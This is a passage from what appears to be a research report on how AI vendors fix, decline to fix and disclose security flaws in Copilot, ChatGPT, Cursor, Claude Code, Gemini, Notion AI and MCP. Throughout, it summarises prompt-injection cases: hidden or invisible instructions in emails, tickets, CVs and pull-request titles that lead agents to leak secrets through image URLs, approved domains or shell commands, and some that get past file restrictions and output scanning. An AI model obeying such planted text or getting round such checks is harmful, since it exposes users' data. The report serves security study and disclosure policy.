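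"Fixed" can also mean different things. For ordinary software in the Zero Day Initiative's sample, it usually means that the vendor has released a patch. It may be less clear when a Copilot flaw has been fixed. Microsoft, writing about hidden instructions that plant memories in Copilot, said that in several cases earlier behaviours "could no longer be reproduced" and that its protections continue to evolve, which is weaker evidence of a fix than a patch. Microsoft told Fortune that it had updated its products to "mitigate" EchoLeak and was adding further defences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak to illustrate what outsiders would need to judge such a repair, including documentation of Copilot's injection defences and a log of changes to them.

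Fix dates can be uncertain as well. Windows Central (2026) wrote that Microsoft had patched Reprompt "as of January 13, 2026", so the fix may have come earlier. One finder's report that ChatGPT had leaked data between users was marked as resolved on Bugcrowd and earned a $2,000 reward, but in its latest message to him, OpenAI said that it was still analysing the flaw after the fix (Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*). Bounty dates don't reliably show when a flaw was fixed either. Microsoft paid Rehberger 78 days before it closed the preview leak, whereas OpenAI paid the Atlas researchers after it released the fix.

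Incomplete fixes also happen in ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues cite a study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. Among the eight AI cases, the first fix failed for at least two, EchoLeak and Tenable's link flaw. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but these failures are consistent with the difficulty of blocking every wording and every channel an attack could use.

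Measuring each report separately also hides how often a closely related flaw returns. After Reprompt, Varonis tried the same kind of link on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page and was surprised that the prompt ran there too. In the resulting attack, SearchLeak, Copilot wrote an image into its answer. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before Microsoft's code could make the image harmless. The page's rules allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a Bing feature passed the stolen text to the attacker (Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*). EchoLeak had also used a permitted Microsoft domain a year earlier.

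In December 2026 Cato AI Labs described three more leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, together called ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open, and one again sent data out in an image address. Microsoft patched them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

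Timing each fix separately understates how long users are exposed when flaws overlap. Varonis told Microsoft about two one-click leaks in Copilot Personal, Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and CoSnitch that December, weeks before the published date of the Reprompt fix. Neither fix took more than 260 days, but going by these dates, Microsoft knew of at least one unfixed leak for 352 days in a row.

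## Which reported flaws did vendors decline to fix, and on what grounds?

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that the flaws in that comparison needed fixing, even when the fixes were slow. In other cases, the vendor decides there is nothing to fix. It may say that users are responsible for what they open, that the product works as designed, or that the attack depends on tricking a person. Some people who report flaws get only a label such as "not applicable", or no reply. Cursor and Notion each rejected a report but later fixed the flaw.

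### "Users are responsible for what they open"

A developer who downloads and builds a stranger's project runs the stranger's code, and no code editor can guarantee that the code is safe. If a vendor accepted every report that begins with "the user opens a malicious project", it would be responsible for software it had never seen. Similarly, cloud companies secure their own computers and leave customers to decide what to run on them.

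Cursor used this argument about a flaw in its code editor. When a developer opens a project, Cursor runs Git, which tracks changes to code. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If a stranger had put a program named git.exe there, Cursor ran it with all the user's permissions, without a click or a warning and without involving the language model. The AI security firm Mindgard tested this by renaming the Windows Calculator and placing it in a project. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, new calculators kept appearing while the project was open.

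Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. A month later, Cursor's head of security replied that an automatic invitation to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne had failed. Mindgard submitted the report there, and the next day it was closed as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw and reopened the report. On 20 January, it confirmed that Cursor had the details. Cursor did not answer Mindgard's requests for an update in February, March and April. Mindgard published on 14 July 2026.

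Mindgard counted more than 197 Cursor versions released in the meantime, though it did not necessarily find the flaw in all of them. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that the newest version the firm had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April.

Cursor replied the day after publication in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). Under its "shared responsibility model", customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring in, and its bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already being there. Cursor added that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a file of exactly that name. Worried customers could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. The company admitted that it had failed to "close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

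In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard accepts that vendors and customers share responsibility, but argues that customers can only be responsible for decisions they can see. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to read them and don't expect that to run anything. Cursor's Workspace Trust setting was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. Cursor had also not shown that the setting stopped this attack, which happened while the project was still loading.

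An earlier case also supports Mindgard's position. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores passwords for Git, had nearly the same flaw on Windows. Its developers treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.0.289, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-26233*. That flaw was also demonstrated with a renamed Calculator. Garraghan told The Hacker News that VS Code, the Microsoft editor that Cursor is based on, does not run the planted file.

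The flaw got a CVE number on 17 July, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) records that the security company VulnCheck, not Cursor, assigned the CVE number.

In August Cursor added a note to its statement. The editor now finds Git on its own, runs it by its full path, and rejects any copy inside the open folder. Cursor told users to update to version 3.13.25 or later.

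The exact date of the repair is uncertain. A customer in the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* cited press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the company had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. The customer's tests on a recent version also suggested that the planted program no longer ran. But Cursor did not mention a fix in its statement of 15 July. Depending on which date is right, the repair came between 210 and 259 days after the first report. Users can still use Git and open any project after the repair, so it is hard to see the original flaw as the customer's responsibility.

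*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) of the security firm Cymulate, reported the same kind of flaw as Cursor's in four other coding tools on Windows. In the table, "CLI" stands for command-line interface, a version of the tool that people use by typing commands.

| Tool | When it ran the planted program | Vendor's answer | State on 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
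| Cursor CLI | At the first prompt after a restart | Closed as "informative"; such findings "lack an attack vector" | Not fixed |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | At startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder | Paid a bounty, lowered the severity to "low" and closed the report | Not fixed, no date promised |
| Google's Gemini CLI | At startup | Accepted the report as valid | Not fixed, no date promised |
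| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | On opening the folder | "Not applicable" | Not fixed |

OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who can remotely replace git.exe already controls the computer. That is true of the user's installed copy of Git, but the attacker in the report didn't replace it. A second copy arrived with the project, like any other project file.

In its answer about its command-line tool, Cursor did not address half of the report. The tool could itself write a working program into the project folder without asking the user, so text on a web page that the agent read could be enough to plant the file, even if the user never opened a malicious project. Cursor's August fix covers the editor, and the announcement does not mention the command-line tool.

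Cursor's argument is stronger in a case from August 2025. The security firm Zenity sent a support email containing hidden instructions, which automatically became a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking system. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, Cursor at least some of the time followed the instructions, searched the code for a secret key and sent it to an outside website. In a reply quoted in Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Cursor called this "a known issue" and advised users to review each connector before installing it and to choose ones that handle trusted content.

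No simple fix would have solved this, since the model has to read tickets to be useful. But the advice was still poor, because a careful developer could have inspected the Jira connector and found nothing wrong with it. A stranger added the malicious text later.

Anthropic also made users responsible for protecting themselves when using Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a person's computer. Cowork could contact only a few approved internet addresses, but these included Anthropic's own programming interface, where any customer can store files. A hidden instruction could make Cowork use the attacker's access key to upload the user's file there, into the attacker's account.

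Rehberger had reported this route to Anthropic in October 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged it, according to Breached.company. Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 with the route still open, and PromptArmor demonstrated the theft two days later. Anthropic advised users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information", although Cowork is meant for organising users' files. A check that the access key belonged to the person using Cowork would have closed this route without limiting what the agent could do for that person. It is unclear when, or whether, Anthropic added one.

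### "It works as designed"

Some features, such as a command window, exist to run programs. Nobody considers it a vulnerability that a command window runs commands, and a filter strict enough to block the dangerous ones would also block much legitimate work. A finder can make any such feature look flawed by assuming that an attacker controls its input. On this view, the fault lies with whoever let the attacker control it.

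Anthropic defends part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, on these grounds. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and handed it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Each connector is a program called a server, and many servers run on the user's own computer. To start a local server, an application passes a command to MCP's software development kit (ready-made code), which runs the command. The application and the server then exchange messages directly through a channel called stdio.

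The kit runs any command it receives. If the command does not start a server, the kit reports an error, but the command has already run. This is dangerous when the application builds the command from text that a stranger can supply, but harmless when the application's developer wrote the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives short examples of both cases.

OX Security, which sells protection for software under development, contacted Anthropic about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. Anthropic declined to change the protocol. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it called the reported behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. The fuller reasoning, according to a summary of the MCP project's security policy, is that a malicious server can already run any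 code once the user has started it, and the protocol's software kit cannot protect the computer from a program meant to run there.

Anthropic also objected on technical grounds that cleaning up the commands would either break the connection method or move the harmful part one layer down. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* calls this Anthropic's strongest objection.

A product called Flowise supports that objection, although OX Security uses it to argue the opposite. Flowise's developers knew about the risk, so they permitted only a few commands and removed special characters. OX Security got past this in one step because one of the permitted commands had an option for running other commands. OX Security takes this as proof that developers can't protect themselves and that the protocol has to do it. But a list of permitted commands inside the kit, one of the changes OX Security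 wanted, could have had the same hole, because servers come in many forms and the general-purpose commands that start them can start nearly anything else.

OX Security also proposed, more persuasively, that the kit refuse commands the developer had not fixed in advance, unless the developer switched on a setting whose name warned that this was unsafe. Once on, the setting would not block any attacks, but developers would see the warning just as they were making the mistake, and those who needed to run other commands would only have to add one line. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes OX Security's argument for such help: "Developers are not security engineers".

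Anthropic instead added a warning to its documentation to use such connectors with caution. The Model Context Protocol's official guidance, *Security Best Practices*, now requires applications that offer one-click setup of a local server to show the user the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox. These rules are sensible for a desktop program with a person in front of it, but they offer little protection to a website whose own server runs commands sent by visitors.

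OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* treats all such products as carriers of a single flaw in MCP. The cases look more varied up close:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications that IBM owns, let anyone who could reach it over a network configure a local server without logging in. OX Security found 915 copies of it open to the internet.
- Letta AI's website did not offer local servers as an option, but its computers still accepted one if a user altered the request.
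- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent change the file that lists MCP servers. A prompt injection could therefore add a new "server" and have it run at once, without any action by the user.

Each of these companies could have fixed its own product by requiring a login, rejecting the altered request or protecting the file. When OX Security published its findings, it listed three of ten affected products as patched, six as reported and one as having a warning.

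For the same reason, the download figure in the title can overstate the risk. Millions of developers have downloaded the kit, but the danger arises only where a stranger's text can reach the command. OX Security estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. It found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and ran commands on six live services.

LangChain and FastMCP, whose software builds on MCP, gave OX Security much the same answer as Anthropic did. flyingpenguin, whose author has built an alternative product, takes the agreement as a sign of shallow thinking. The vendors could equally agree because the answer is right for a component whose job is to start programs. Anthropic's refusal to filter commands seems defensible to both the vendors that gave the same answer and outsiders, but the same argument does not support its refusal of the warning setting.

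Google gave a similar answer about Antigravity, a coding tool it released in November 2025. A researcher who publishes as P1njc70r reported that instructions hidden in code comments or documentation could make the tool leak data through an image address, the same route that affected ChatGPT for two years. According to Willison, Google marked the report as "intended behavior".

PromptArmor then demonstrated a more elaborate theft. A web page posing as a guide for programmers contained instructions in letters one pixel high. Antigravity's model read them, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and opened an outside website with the stolen data in the address. Two safeguards should have prevented this. By default, Antigravity blocked the model from opening files that the user had marked as private, but the model printed their contents with an ordinary system command. The tool's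 browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create a page and read the requests sent to it.

An agent that reads web pages will sometimes obey them, and Google could fairly call that a limit of the technology. The gaps in the approved list and the file restriction were not such a limit, because both were ordinary access rules. Google could have removed webhook.site from the list without harming anyone's work. The phrase "intended behavior" is also hard to reconcile with Google's own page for bounty hunters. By 25 November, that page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" that the company was working to fix. Google paid no reward for such reports, but it was no longer defending the behaviour. It is unclear how much Google has fixed since then.

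### "It is social engineering"

Software vendors have good reason to decline reports of flaws that depend on social engineering, which means tricking a person into doing something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake website. Someone who can persuade a user to paste strange text into a chatbot could probably persuade the same user to do something worse, and a patch can't make people less trusting. If the only result is a wrong answer on the user's own screen, no protection has failed, so the vendor has nothing to repair.

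Google took this position in 2025 on hidden text in Gemini. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. A person sees an ordinary sentence, while the model also receives a second message written in these invisible characters. Selecting the text or changing its colour doesn't reveal the message, as it would with white text on a white background.

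Google's reasoning holds for a plain chat, where Gemini can only answer, but it is much weaker once the model has tools. According to Willison's summary of the August 2025 reports, Rehberger found that Jules, Google's coding agent, obeyed invisible instructions because it runs on Gemini. A developer could read a bug description, see nothing suspicious and hand it to Jules, which would follow the hidden part. Jules also had unrestricted internet access, so an attacker could then control it remotely. The developer in this example isn't tricked in the usual sense, because they read the text first, as a careful person should, and use the agent for its normal purpose.

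An application can also partly fix the problem with ordinary code that deletes invisible characters before the text reaches the model, whatever the hidden message says. Such a filter would have to keep some of them, because some languages and emoji use invisible characters legitimately. The flag of Scotland, for example, is a black flag followed by several of them. Filtering wouldn't stop visible prompt injections, but it would let users trust that they had seen the text they were passing on. It is unclear whether Gemini still acts on such characters.

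In a related case, the security firm Permiso told OpenAI in 2026 that web pages can turn an assistant's summary into a phishing message, which tries to trick the reader into giving up a password or other secret. The attack works only if the user is fooled, so it is social engineering even on a strict definition. But a stranger's message is more convincing when it appears in the assistant's own answer. Although a vendor can't prevent every deceptive summary, it can show which links came from the page, so that readers know whom they would be trusting.

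### "Not applicable", or no answer

A company that receives many bad reports can't answer each one at length. Bounty platforms therefore offer short labels, and a finder who quickly receives a "not applicable" at least knows the report's status. The label reveals little about the flaw, however, because it can mean that the report is wrong, that the product is out of scope or that the reviewer misunderstood the report.

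Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, closed a report this way in December 2025. Its assistant, Notion AI, can suggest edits and asks the user to accept or reject them. PromptArmor found that the edit was already in the document and on the screen before the user answered.

In the demonstration, a user uploaded a job applicant's CV and asked for help with a hiring document. Hidden text in the CV made Notion AI gather the salaries and interview notes from the hiring document and add them to an image URL. The browser requested the image as soon as the edit appeared, so the attacker already had the data when the user clicked "reject".

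According to Breached.company's timeline, PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December and resubmitted the report the same day in a different format at Notion's request. Notion closed it as "Not Applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, and a day later Notion confirmed the vulnerability and released a fix. The fix came 15 days after the report, faster than any AI fix in the earlier comparison except OpenAI's repair of the shared-link takeover. Notion could evidently have fixed the flaw as soon as someone recognised it.

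Superhuman, an email product, had a comparable leak that January. PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction in an email could make Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of messages to a Google form through an image address. Superhuman treated the report as a security incident, switched off the vulnerable features and told PromptArmor when to expect repairs. Both products leaked data by loading an image, and both companies could stop it, so their different first responses depended more on who read the report than on the flaw.

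Vendors often did not respond to Rehberger about the flaws in his August 2025 series, the Month of AI Bugs, and their silence is harder to interpret than a label. The 15 reports from the first half of the month covered ten products, and vendors had left many of the flaws unfixed past his deadlines.

At least three of the 15 flaws have been fixed, but Willison's summary gives no total, and a reliable one would require retesting every product. The flaw in Amp, a coding agent, was fixed, according to the title of the report on it. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw in Claude Code, and OpenAI's changes around that August stopped the attack on ChatGPT's image check.

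Eight of the 15 reports concerned three coding agents, Devin, OpenHands and Jules. These agents work unsupervised on tasks people give them, with a command window and internet access. Rehberger found that Devin had no protection against injected instructions to run commands. It could leak secrets through its browser, its command window or an image, and one of its tools could open the computer it was working on to outsiders. OpenHands downloaded and ran a malicious program because a web page described it as a support tool.

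Willison thought that fixing most of the flaws left open would have made the products much less useful. That fits these three agents well. A vendor could close the image leak in Devin, but the same data could still leave through the browser or the command window, and an agent could hardly write and test software without them. A vendor could reasonably give customers this argument for leaving a flaw open, but one that says nothing for 120 days has not given it to anyone.

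The Claude Code flaw was easier to repair. The agent needed permission to run most commands, but not a few that look up internet addresses, and Rehberger showed that those lookups could carry stolen data. Anthropic corrected the overly broad list of exempt commands in version 1.0.4, in June 2025, two months before he published.

### Which refusals were defensible?

The last column of the table shows, for each of the main cases, whether fixing the flaw would have taken away something users want. A "no" means that the vendor had an ordinary bug to fix, whatever it called the report.

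| Case | Vendor's ground | Latest known state | Defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor, planted program | The customer chose the project | Fixed by August 2026 | No |
| The same flaw in Codex and Cursor CLI | "Not applicable"; no attack vector | Open in June 2026 | No |
| Cursor, instructions in a Jira ticket | Users should review their connectors | Open in August 2025 | Mostly |
| Claude Cowork, upload to another account | Users should keep sensitive files away | Open in January 2026 | No |
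| MCP, starting local servers | Works as designed | Unchanged, with more guidance | Mostly |
| Antigravity, data theft | Intended behaviour, then a known issue | Fix under way in November 2025 | Only for the model's obedience |
| Gemini, invisible text | Social engineering | Unclear | Only without tools |
| Notion AI, edits shown before approval | "Not applicable" | Fixed in January 2026 | No |

The test's weakness is that it doesn't measure how urgent a fix is. Cursor's repair shows that the flaw could be fixed, but not that it should have come before all its engineers' other work. GitHub was more honest about priorities in its answer on Copilot CLI. It accepted the finding, paid for it, and said the behaviour might not change immediately. Customers can disagree with the priority GitHub gave the fix.

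Several of the refusals also confused whether a report qualifies for a bounty with whether the flaw endangers customers. Cursor and Google were entitled to decide which reports earn money, but as Mindgard points out, a report that earns nothing may still describe something that needs fixing. Google's list of known issues in Antigravity treated the two questions separately, whereas Cursor's first public statement answered a question about safety mainly by citing its bounty rules.

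Many reports describe two flaws. In the Antigravity case, the model followed a stranger's instructions, and the approved list allowed the data to be sent out. A vendor that looks only at why the model followed the instructions can overlook the faulty list, which is much easier to fix.

The same company can also judge similar reports differently. *CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, June 2026) describes a flaw shared by Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each tool trusted settings in a Windows folder that any user of the computer could change, so one user could plant commands that ran in another's session, even an administrator's. All four vendors could have declined to fix it because the attacker needed an account on the machine, a reason at least as good as those above. Kalendarov and colleagues said that Anthropic, which had refused to change MCP two months earlier,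 acted the most responsibly of the four.

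## Who is told when a flaw is fixed on the vendor's own servers?

When a vendor fixes a program that people install, it has to send them an update, whose version number security teams can compare with an advisory. A server-side fix to ChatGPT or Copilot reaches everyone at once, but users install nothing and have no version number to check. Users can't learn that the flaw existed unless the vendor or whoever found the flaw publishes something.

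### Hosted products on the CVE list

The CVE list developed around installed software. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, since replaced, required a numbering authority to check whether customers could install or control the affected software, or whether the flaw existed only in an online service. Version 4.0 of the rules, from May 2024, made numbering "technology neutral", according to the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

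The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, prohibit an authority from refusing a vulnerability a CVE number solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They also recommend publishing and numbering any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, or that requires anyone besides the vendor to act or assess a risk. Records that cover only hosted services must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" so that security teams can filter them out.

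Vendors still have a lot of discretion, because the rules recommend numbering a vulnerability but don't require it. A vendor that is a numbering authority also gets the first chance to number flaws in its own products. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to number it. But the rules forbid numbers for flaws that nobody intends to publish, so when a vendor fixes a hosted product and says nothing, the flaw gets onto the list only if the finder goes public.

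Microsoft issues CVE numbers for some hosted flaws even though customers have nothing to install. *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, dated 18 August 2026, is the Microsoft Security Response Center's entry for CoSnitch, the Copilot leak that took at least 230 days to fix. The entry lists the product as "Copilot Web", with no version. Microsoft rates the flaw critical and records no exploitation. It explains that because users need to do nothing, it issued the number for "further transparency". Microsoft credits Varonis's researcher, another outside finder and a Microsoft employee.

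A customer can learn from this entry that the flaw existed and that Microsoft has fixed it. But the entry leaves out when the flaw first appeared, when Varonis reported it, and the fact that the attack used Copilot's ability to save memories. Users who wanted to know what to check had to read Varonis's account.

### The gaps in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft does not give every hosted flaw such an entry. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without properly recording it in the audit log, the record an organisation keeps of who opened what. When Copilot summarised a file, the log normally showed that it had opened the file for that user, but not if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. Korman describes the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

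An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files unnoticed. Users could also trigger the flaw by accident. Korman came across it while testing a product that relied on the log, when he noticed that entries were missing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the flaw somewhat more narrowly, as a gap in the contents of log entries for files stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service.

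Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed its staff trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August, 44 days after his report, and that he could publish on 18 August.

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number. Microsoft replied that it issued them when "customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. He pointed out that Microsoft's own policy was different. Microsoft then gave another reason, that it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". On a 14 August call, Microsoft told him it did not plan to inform customers.

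Korman accepts that the second reason follows Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy conflicts with the CVE rules, which also cover flaws that require others to assess a risk. His objection is persuasive in this case because the fix made new log entries reliable but could not fill in the old ones, and only customers can judge how much any gaps matter. A hospital that uses the log to show who has opened patient records, or a company that has produced it as evidence in a lawsuit, would need to know that entries before 18 August 2025 might be incomplete.

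Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Customers could have learned from an entry on the CVE list at that point not to rely fully on the log, and Microsoft might have found it harder to leave the problem open for another year.

### Three coding agents and no advisory

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code project. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as keys that let a program use a paid service or change the project.

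Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change. Claude followed them, ran commands and included the results in its review, which the tool posted as a comment. Anthropic asked whether the same method could expose access keys, and Guan showed that it could. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid Guan $100 and added a warning to the tool's documentation.

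Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University then found that similar attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Copilot Agent was the hardest to attack. GitHub had limited the secrets the agent could see, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network access, but Guan got past all three protections. The attack also required a user to assign the malicious task to Copilot, though the task's instructions were invisible on the page. GitHub first called the report a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid for the report in March 2026. The table draws on Lyons and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

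| Agent | Where the instructions were | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue (a bug report or task) | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Invisible comment in an issue | $500 | Classed it as a known limitation of the design |

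When Guan published his findings in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued an advisory or a CVE number. They also did not answer Lyons's questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that without an advisory or CVE number, the scanners businesses use to find vulnerable software have nothing to search for.

Microsoft's reason for silence about the audit log, that the fix reaches everyone automatically, doesn't apply to the Anthropic and Google tools. Project owners add these tools to their own automated jobs and can pin them, or keep them on one chosen version. Guan told Lyons he was certain that some users had pinned a version with the flaw. Those users don't get a fix made in a later version.

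Anthropic added a warning to the documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and advised project owners to approve outside contributors' changes before the tool runs on them. Even users with the newest version needed to follow this advice, but owners who had set up the tool before November 2025 had little reason to reread the documentation. An advisory would have brought the advice to existing users.

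The fixes were also partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, though he had not fully tested this. He said Google's change left Gemini with the same tools as before.

### What users may need to do after a fix

A fix stops further theft through the same flaw, but keys and passwords an attacker has already copied remain valid until their owner replaces them. In Guan's attack, the owner might find no obvious sign of the theft because, as Lyons notes, the attacker could change the title back to something harmless, close the proposed change and delete the tool's comment.

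Attackers can also leave something behind in the product, such as the false memories that several of the Copilot attacks could plant. Fixing the flaw does not by itself remove these memories. Unless the vendor finds and deletes them, users have to look through their saved memories themselves, and few will do that without a reason.

An organisation can check its logs for signs of an attack if it still has the logs and knows what to look for. Microsoft automatically logs the use of Copilot for organisations that have auditing switched on. It also collects logs on other companies' AI applications, which it keeps for 180 days. If a flaw in one of those applications took as long to fix as CoSnitch, and customers heard about it only after the fix, the log entries from the day the flaw was reported would have been gone for at least seven weeks.

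Planted memories make this problem worse, because an attacker can add them gradually and use them much later. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and companies, including one from Microsoft's security response team, to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. EU law requires certain AI logs to be kept for six months, and the researchers warn that this period may end before anyone notices such an attack. The law also doesn't specify that the logs must cover changes to an agent's memory. The researchers want reports to include every time an agent reads or writes its memory, but they found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents.

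Individual users of ChatGPT or Copilot usually have no audit log, but they can review their chat history and saved memories and change any password they typed into a conversation. To decide whether this is worth doing, they need to know roughly when the flaw could be exploited, which features it affected and what an attacker could have taken.

### The case for saying nothing

Microsoft's argument that customers don't need to do anything is reasonable for many hosted flaws. If a finder reports a leak that nobody else has used, and the vendor's logs are good enough to confirm this, an announcement would mostly cause worry. But the argument depends on those logs, which customers can't inspect. It also fails when the flaw has damaged something the customer relies on, as with the audit log.

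A vendor could also argue that more notices would bury the important ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before April. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official who has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure, said at DEF CON in August that "not all vulnerabilities matter", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Security teams already struggle to decide what to patch first, and they have nothing to patch when a vendor has already fixed a flaw on its own servers.

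This is a good argument against sending every customer an alert, but a much weaker one against keeping a public record. The CVE tag for hosted services lets a busy team hide such entries, and a team investigating a past leak can still search for them. Vendors could also limit entries to serious flaws, as Microsoft does. However, a severity threshold can exclude a flaw like the one in the audit log, whose consequences vary greatly between customers.

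Prompt injection raises a further difficulty because it may not look like a discrete vulnerability. The Next Web describes such flaws as a grey zone with no established framework for disclosure. The CVE rules give vendors some support for not assigning these flaws a number. They recommend against counting it as a vulnerability when someone merely gets past a detection method that is bound to be imperfect, so a new wording that gets past an injection filter might not qualify for a CVE number.

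Guan's attacks went further because they exposed access keys. The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, and the rules recommend that an authority assign a number when it can't decide whether a flaw qualifies. Vendors have also numbered comparable flaws before. Pustozerova and colleagues list CVE numbers for EchoLeak, Reprompt and a flaw in GitHub Copilot. Anthropic scored the flaw in its review tool at 9.4, higher than the 8.8 Microsoft gave CoSnitch, a flaw it published.

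Secrecy is easier to justify when a fix is incomplete, because a detailed notice could help attackers adapt. But a notice can leave out the details of the attack. Anthropic had already stated in its public documentation that the review tool was vulnerable to prompt injection. An advisory repeating that statement, along with the advice on approving outside contributors, would have given attackers no new information.

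### How the AI companies announce flaws now

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July 2026. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) had already counted 27 flaws with CVE numbers in Anthropic's products by 12 May, the earliest from August 2025. The review tool's missing number was therefore not part of a general practice of keeping Anthropic's products off the CVE list.

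Under the CVE rules, a company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products must publish information about those flaws on a page that anyone can read without logging in. Since August, it must also let people request a number without accepting terms that would hinder publication. If it doesn't, it loses its right to be the first to assign a number. Anthropic's bounty asks finders to keep a flaw private until the company gives permission, so it would probably not meet the August requirement on its own.

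Anthropic is more open about flaws it finds in other people's software. It keeps a public page of running totals (Anthropic, 2026), which on 2 November showed 5,087 findings reported to software maintainers, 629 patched and 733 advisories or CVE numbers issued. For findings still private, the page lists a hash commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A vendor could use the same method for flaws in its own hosted products, publishing the fingerprint when a report arrives and the details after the fix. Outsiders could then see how many reports were waiting and for how long.

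The CVE programme is also trying out a special role for AI companies that use their models to find flaws. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* will run for six months before a review. Participants should assign a CVE number to every qualifying flaw they disclose publicly, whatever its severity. Microsoft's practice for its own hosted products is less strict, as the audit-log case showed. The pilot supplements the ordinary rules, so it does not oblige an AI company to disclose a flaw in its own chatbot.

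OpenAI has explained some of its defences in detail, but not always when it introduced them. It began checking image addresses in ChatGPT in December 2023 and published the reasoning behind the newer version of this check in January 2026. Check Point and Parameter Labs provided the technical details of two flaws that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT's web page preview in autumn 2026. Users who don't read security news could easily not have heard of either flaw.

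Lyons reported that Google credited Guan and four colleagues with finding the Gemini flaw but published no advisory for the people using the tool. Google did list Antigravity's known prompt injection problems on its page for bug bounty hunters, but ordinary users were unlikely to see them there.

### What the public registers hold

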